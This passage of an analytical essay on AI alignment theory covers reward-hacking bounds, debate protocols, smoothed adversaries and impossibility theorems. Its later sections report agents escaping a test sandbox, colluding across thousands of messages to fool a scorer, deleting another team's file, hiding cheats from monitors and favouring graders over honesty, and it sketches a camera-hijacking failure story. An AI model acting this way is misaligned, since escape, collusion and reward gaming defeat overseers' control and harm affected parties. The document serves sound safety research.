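That figure is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement is hard. In the earlier version, Nayebi calculates a number with 26 billion digits for a task with only one possible state, where the agents have nothing to disagree about.

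Sampling procedures have a lower bound too. If two priors differ only by a small amount ν on a rare state, the agents need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. Nayebi sets ν to about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in D, the number of states.

This case is finely tuned. With 100 states, it involves a probability below 10⁻⁴³. If noise spread 1% of each agent's belief evenly over all the states, every state would have a probability of at least 0.0001, and 10,000 samples would include any given state at least once on average. The number of samples needed would then be proportional to D instead of exponential in it, though still far too large when D is 10⁹⁰.

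Nayebi concludes from these bounds that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because finite samples miss rare, harmful states. Finite samples do miss some of them. If a harmful state turns up once in a million samples, a thousand samples have a 99.9% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of catching it takes three million. But reward hacking also requires the reward to be wrong in that state and the system to reach it, and the theorem doesn't prove that either will happen.

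Missing the state hardly affects agreement either, because it changes the average of an objective between 0 and 1 by at most a millionth. It matters only if the state involves a harm about a million times larger than everyday stakes. Scaling such an objective to fit between 0 and 1 shrinks everyday differences to about a millionth, so ε must be even smaller than that.

Nayebi recommends concentrating samples where safety is most at stake. Suppose the one-in-a-million state occurs only in a recognisable type of situation that makes up one case in 10,000. About 300 samples drawn only from that type then give a 95% chance of finding the state.

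### Noise in the messages

Noise helps Nayebi prove that agents with limited computing power reach agreement. Each agent adds a little random noise to its announcements, and this noise also serves as a simple model of an agent that obscures its intentions. The proof requires the noise to have a probability density with a bounded derivative, so that the density never jumps. Gaussian noise and the triangular noise that Nayebi uses both meet this requirement, but uniform noise doesn't, because its density drops suddenly to zero at both ends.

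Sudden drops in the noise density are a problem because listeners know only roughly what the speaker would say in each state. Suppose the speaker's estimate in the true state is 0.5, the noise is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, and the announcement is 0.50995. A listener who thinks the estimate in that state would be 0.4999 will wrongly rule the state out, because the announcement would then be impossible. With triangular noise over the same range, the same error of 0.0001 changes the density by at most 1% of its peak.

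As in smoothed analysis, blurring stops a tiny error from having a large effect. But here the agents add the noise themselves, and an AI that is hiding something needn't add independent noise of any shape. Nayebi calls for research on richer concealment, such as learned steganography, in which a system hides information inside ordinary messages. The proof also assumes the bounded derivative, but it doesn't show that agents would fail to agree under uniform noise.

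### Debate and flaws that nobody can locate

Debate is meant to help a weak judge get correct answers from strong AIs that may be dishonest. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI breaks its argument into sub-claims and another picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed sub-claim until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If each claim is split into ten sub-claims, over six levels, the full argument can have a million steps, and the judge checks only one of them.

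*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. A second AI objects to one function, then to one step within it, then to a claim about a library that the step uses. The judge only has to check which version of the library is installed.

The 2018 theorem allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) reduced the computing power needed for honest debating to a practical amount, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. If they don't, a dishonest debater can use an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

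Suppose x is the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can only guess which. Even if the opponent guesses correctly, the debater can split that range into ten more. Limits based on cryptography apply to typical cases by design, so noise in the choice of case does not remove them. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments, so the problem is not confined to number theory.

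### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make the opponent's job easier. The prover, Alice, still divides her claim into sub-claims. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. Bob's next set of probabilities settles the bet, except in the last round, when human judgement settles it.

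In the factoring example, Bob can say that x is certainly not prime, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 10% chance of containing it. Alice can't expect to win a bet against these probabilities unless she knows where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average gain from such bets close to zero without needing much more computing power than she has. His overhead includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This factor is about 500 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that consults the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, so the proof doesn't show that training would find such a Bob.

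### When a small error can reverse the conclusion

An honest Alice must also be able to win, and for this the proof assumes that her argument is stable. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and z′ a random set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$\Pr[z'_i\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

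This must hold no matter how the errors in different sub-claims are related. The table shows four true conclusions that each depend on nine sub-claims, where Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most one percentage point.

| What the conclusion requires | Errors needed to reverse it | Greatest chance of reversal | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine steps of a chain | 1 | 9% | 9 |
| A majority of nine studies, when five are in favour | 1 | 5% | 5 |
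| A majority of nine studies, when six are in favour | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| A majority of nine studies, when all are in favour | 5 | 1.8% | 1.8 |

In the third row, the six favourable studies together contain at most 0.06 errors on average. Since a reversal takes two errors, its probability is at most 0.03.

The problem is worst for long arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 necessary steps, and Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. He then treats her conclusion as certainly false. But his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can win almost nothing by betting on any of them. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if one step really were wrong and nobody could find it, so the protocol can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from one with a hidden flaw, and it rejects both.

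Stability prevents Bob from hiding a large error in this way. If ρ is 3 and Bob is 90 percentage points off about the main claim, his next probabilities must either contradict that estimate, which loses him the bet, or be at least 30 points off about some sub-claim. One level further down, he must be at least 10 points off. The protocol triples the stakes each round, so his penalty doesn't shrink with the error. If ρ were 9, the error could shrink to 10 points and then to about 1, while the stakes only tripled each round.

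The protocol could raise the stakes ninefold instead, but that would slow training. Developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal from d levels. With five levels, that is 243 debates if ρ is 3 and 59,049 if ρ is 9.

### Stability as a form of smoothness

Stability is a smoothness condition, similar to a Lipschitz condition. It limits how much the conclusion can change when the probabilities of the sub-claims change slightly. Smoothed analysis relies on random noise, but here an adversary, Bob, chooses how the errors combine, so the condition has to cover the worst combination. If the errors were independent, the six-to-three majority would be reversed about 0.15% of the time instead of 3%, but the chain would still fail 8.6% of the time instead of 9%.

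The argument must also be stable to begin with. Noise in the evidence doesn't make a chain of nine necessary steps any less fragile. Alice has to find a different argument, such as one that relies on several studies and still holds if any one of them is wrong.

The definition in the first version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The correction of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each sub-claim instead. The first version also proposed making arguments stable with majority votes over independent evidence. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that correlated evidence could make this method fail, although its author notes that no debate researcher has checked the argument. The corrected condition allows for any correlation. If all nine studies used the same data and that data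 had a 1% chance of being flawed, the flaw would reverse the majority at most 1% of the time, well within the limits in the table.

### What debate leaves unchecked

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe, because an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. This requirement could exclude a lot of mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a proof. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest. Whether a different protocol could work without stability is an open question.

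The judge can also be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate assumption. Irving warns that systematic bias can make the outcome unsafe even before training is considered. Many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and Irving observes that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can answer honestly and still reveal information it shouldn't in the transcript.

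Finally, the guarantee covers only most questions. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy. With ρ = 3 and five levels, Alice then answers more than 95% of questions correctly if the share of questions on which her argument is unstable and the share on which she can't answer the sub-claims are each at most about 1 in 73,000. The theorem doesn't identify which questions she may get wrong, and it gives disastrous and trivial mistakes the same weight.

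## When the system itself looks for the bad case

The debate guarantee in the last section allows mistakes on a small share of questions, and noise makes several of the earlier failures rare. That rarity is reassuring when cases come up by chance, but much less so when an AI searches through the cases for whatever scores highest.

### Chance and search

Suppose one case in a million is bad. A thousand random trials, like the thousand samples in the last section, have a 0.1% chance of hitting a bad case, and ten million have a 99.995% chance. A search that learns from each trial can need far fewer. If there are a million cases and each trial shows which half of the remaining cases contains the bad one, 20 trials are enough.

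A system that examines ten million answers will come across some bad ones, but it picks a bad one only if that answer scores higher than the good ones. In the earlier example with a million answers, the proxy gave a bad answer the highest reward, so searching harder made the system more likely to pick it. If the proxy had mistakenly given that answer a reward of −2 instead, the system would have avoided it by searching harder.

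It also matters whether the noise comes before or after the adversary chooses the input. Smoothed analysis adds it afterwards. An adversary who wants 1,000 voters to tie, when 10% of them cast random ballots, succeeds at most 6% of the time. But an adversary who can hold 50 such elections gets at least one tie 95% of the time. And if the adversary can see and change the final ballots, the noise gives hardly any protection, because changing five or six is typically enough to create a tie.

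### *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues from a series of theorems that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. Yao anticipates the objection that these are worst-case results, like the one showing that the sorting method quicksort can be very slow, and gives four reasons why worst cases matter more for AI. First, capable systems are optimisers, so if their goals are wrong, they seek out edge cases. Second, greater capability raises the stakes, so people can tolerate fewer errors, but it also makes a system better at finding the rare cases that cause them. Third, a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average behaviour offers little reassurance. Fourth, conditions change after testing, partly because a system may behave well only during tests.

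The two reasons about search are the most important, but they assume that the system already has the wrong goals. The danger of a single catastrophic failure doesn't depend on search. As Yao calculates, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions fails about every 12 days. But high stakes don't matter if noise reduces the probability of failure to zero, as Gaussian noise does for an exact tie between two rewards. Changing conditions are a good objection to average-case analysis, which fixes the distribution of cases in advance. They are a weaker objection to smoothed analysis, which lets an adversary choose the conditions, as long as some noise remains.

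The theorems are weaker than the argument for taking them seriously. One is that checking a policy for safety is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every policy. Yao extends this to checks that tolerate a small error rate, but only if that rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have. With n yes-or-no inputs and all combinations equally likely, the smallest rate is 2^(−n), which is about one in a billion for 30 inputs and less than 10^(−30) for 100. Yao claims that checking any sufficiently complex system is intractable at a tolerance of one in a billion, but the theorem stops covering that tolerance as systems get larger.

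Random testing can check such a tolerance. Three billion tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 tests a second, they take about five weeks. This confidence applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests, so it doesn't limit what an optimiser could find. This limitation supports Yao's point about search, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

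According to another theorem, safe policies have zero volume among all policies, so training would almost never find one. Yet when Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, 186 of them (0.372%) met the safety threshold. The proof assumes that a tiny change can make a safe policy unsafe, but this is true only of policies on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The safe region inside that boundary may have positive volume even though the boundary itself has none.

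A third theorem assumes that only one behaviour is safe. For policies that answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no inputs, this makes one policy in 2^1024 safe. If instead ten of the combinations have a forbidden answer, one policy in 1,024 is safe.

### Solutions for the worst plausible case

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, also concentrates on worst cases, but uses them to design methods. *My research methodology* (2021) describes how he alternates between proposing a way to train AI and looking for a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the proposal, however unlikely the story is.

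In one story, an AI predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, so its search finds a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows false footage that the raters like. Christiano thinks this sort of failure is likely eventually but far from certain. To reject the method, it is enough that nothing known about the world rules the story out.

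Requiring a story to be "plausible" rules out some contrived cases. Another of Christiano's stories involved an AI that simulates the world in terms of atoms, including the computer it runs on. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer, so Christiano dropped this version, but he found a more complicated one with the same alignment problem.

This approach is practical because thinking of one failure takes less time than working out how a method usually behaves, and a solution that survives every failure story doesn't depend on guesses about future AI. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding such a solution at 25–50%, and he expected that even a failed attempt would identify simple "hard cases" that show why alignment is difficult.

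Critics may object that the stories involve unrealistically simple AI systems. Christiano replies that if a method fails for simple reasoning, it is unlikely to work for complicated reasoning. A more serious difficulty, which Christiano acknowledges, is that nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. A story can fit everything we know and still be as improbable as a hundred coin flips all landing heads. A worry as vague as "nobody fully controls what a neural network learns" would rule out every proposal. Christiano's remedy is to keep adding detail until a story either contradicts something known or seems sound. This makes the approach good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give the probability that a rejected method would fail.

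### An adversary whose choices stay spread out

Learning theory offers a way to limit a searching adversary without assuming that the cases are random. Suppose numbers between 0 and 1 arrive one at a time, and a learner must guess whether each is above or below a hidden threshold, then finds out the correct answer.

An adversary free to choose any point can make the threshold impossible to learn. It starts with 0.5 and declares the learner's guess wrong, whatever it was. If the learner said "above", the threshold must be higher than 0.5, so the adversary next picks 0.75. It keeps choosing the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be. The learner is wrong every time, although some threshold fits all the answers. Guessing at random only reduces the errors to half the rounds on average.

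The Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds for which an adversary can keep up such a trap, and for thresholds it is infinite. But the trap needs more precision each round, and after 20 rounds the remaining interval is less than a millionth wide. When σ is 0.01, the smoothed adversary described earlier, whose density never exceeds 1/σ times the uniform density, hits that interval with a probability of at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The first six or seven halvings work much as before, and after that the adversary misses more and more often.

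Haghtalab and colleagues proved that this restriction makes learning possible even if the adversary sees everything that has happened so far. They measure success by regret, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, some method keeps its expected regret over T rounds to at most

$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}}\;+\;d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}.$$

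Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, because no threshold can put the smaller of two numbers above it and the larger below. With σ = 0.01, the formula gives about 390 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and about 4,300 in a million, so the learner makes extra mistakes in about 4% of rounds in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Against a free adversary, the rate stays at 50% or more.

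The noise can be extremely small. If σ falls from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰, the figure for 10,000 rounds rises only from 390 to about 600. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018) found in *Online Learning* that exponentially small noise also makes it possible to learn rules that divide a space with a flat boundary, which have an infinite Littlestone dimension too.

The proof by Haghtalab and colleagues matches the adversary's choices with a set of uniform random draws that is larger by a factor of about 1/σ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every case the adversary produces is also among these draws. So if a random sample of that size would almost never contain a bad case, the adversary will almost never produce one either.

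This limits an adversary that makes many choices but doesn't stop it. When the bad cases fill a millionth of the space and σ is 0.01, the chance of a hit is at most 10% in 1,000 choices, but it can reach 63% in 10,000 and 99% in 50,000. The chance stays at zero, however many choices the adversary makes, only if the bad cases have zero volume.

For some problems, spreading out the adversary's choices isn't enough to prevent the bad case. Haghtalab and colleagues also study a task in which arrows arrive one at a time and a method must add or subtract each one, keeping the running total short. An adversary can pick arrows nearly at right angles to the total, which lengthen it whether the method adds or subtracts them. Slightly spreading out the choices doesn't prevent this, because there is a band of nearly perpendicular arrows. The total stays short if the arrows must also favour no direction.

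### Whether an AI's choices are spread out

The uniform distribution is a poor baseline for a language model, since nearly all strings of text are gibberish. The model's behaviour before optimisation is a better one. A system that draws 100 answers from the original model and returns the best one can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely as the original model does. Its choices therefore satisfy the condition with σ = 0.01 relative to that baseline, and an answer that the original model gives once in a million times appears at most once in 10,000. If the system draws ten million answers, σ is 10⁻⁷ and the limit on that answer's probability is above 1, which guarantees nothing.

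Reinforcement learning imposes no such ceiling. A trained model can give the same answer every time, even one the original model almost never gave. The results on heavy-tailed error showed that the usual penalty for departing from the original doesn't create a ceiling either, although the χ² penalty nearly does.

Noise in the outside world may blur the effects of an AI's choice. For example, a robot's hand can slip, and people respond unpredictably to a persuasive message. Noise offers much less protection in software, because the same command on the same computer usually has the same effect, and an agent whose command fails can try again.

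Correlated choices weaken the protection further. Suppose each of 1,000 copies of a model has a 1% chance of misusing some permission. If the copies choose independently, about ten will misuse it, and the chance that 50 or more do is negligible. If they all respond to the same feature of the situation, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but an overseer who could handle ten failures might not handle a thousand. The theorem about adaptive adversaries doesn't cover agents that copy one another. It allows choices to depend on earlier ones, but each new choice must still be spread out once the earlier ones are known.

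In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of bounds: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

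Sharing also speeds up the search. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a loophole, there is an 11% chance that at least one will find it. Once that agent tells the others, they can all use the loophole.

### Loopholes that trained systems find

According to the search argument, trained systems will exploit flaws in their scoring without anyone asking them to, and tests confirm this. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Neon and Hydrogen, in 8.0% and 18.6%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a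 large file that another team was still using.

The samples are small, so the estimated cheating rates are imprecise. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the large differences between models suggest that training affects how much a system cheats. Some of the most capable models cheated least, which counts against Yao's claim that making AI more capable generally makes it less safe. But even at a rate of 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 independent runs is 55%.

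A measured rate may also be low because some cheating is well hidden. In a separate study of cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for rule-breaking actions. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find more harmful cheats that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

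Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models seek approval from their grader, meaning whatever process scores their work. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained each copy further on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another set implied the reverse. They then gave each model a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

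A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about what the grader rewards made much less difference. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. There was little change when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more obedient to everyone. Training that taught a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards what it believed the grader rewards from 33 to 86 percentage points.

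These results matter for rare errors. If a grader is wrong about one case in a million, a system that tries things at random will seldom encounter the error, but one that works out what the grader rewards could find it directly. When the grader is right, the second system behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' goals, so developers can't tell the two apart with ordinary tests.

These two studies show that many systems will exploit a flaw once they know about it, but not that a system can find a flaw as rare as one in a million. Højmark and colleagues told the models what the grader wanted, and the loopholes in Gray Swan's scenarios were easy enough for some models to exploit in most runs. The studies therefore give good reason to distrust small regions of bad cases, but no reason to fear exact coincidences that noise would break after the system had made its choice.

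### Three uses of the theorems

Großmann uses impossibility theorems to argue that alignment "is not solvable", citing Yao, Agarwal's result on certification and the theorem on hackable rewards, among others. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable and that the hardness results don't cover every restricted system, but concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. That conclusion is reasonable, but the theorems are only part of the support for it. They rule out a general procedure for certifying every system, but a developer can choose a system that is easier to check. Several theorems with different demands also don't combine into one stronger theorem, because a particular design may not need to meet all of those demands.

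*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, treats impossibility results as design specifications. Each of its 16 specifications gives a boundary that a designer can calculate, the consequence of crossing it and a rule for staying within it. For example, if a system finds documents, ranks them and then writes an answer, a single score can't show which stage caused a mistake. The rule is therefore to use at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

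A designer can act on a theorem used this way, but only if the boundary marks a real danger. For instance, a designer who insisted on exact honesty from raters could lose most of the achievable reward to prevent lies that would gain the raters almost nothing. Rules that work separately may also fail when combined. Guo divides the specifications into four areas, which form six pairs, and proves a combined guarantee for only one pair. An attempt on another pair ran into obstacles, and the other four pairs remain open.

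Third, a theorem can warn against a particular method, which is how Christiano treats failure stories. This use requires the least of a theorem, because the bad case only has to be one that the method could plausibly meet. Yao proves, for example, that for any finite set of tests there is a policy that passes them all and behaves catastrophically on some other input. This is weak as a proof that AI can't be made safe, since it doesn't show that training would produce such a policy. It is a much stronger warning against relying on a fixed set of tests, because a system that has seen the tests in training can learn to pass them without behaving well elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Drawing new tests at random also helps, but would still miss most very rare failures.
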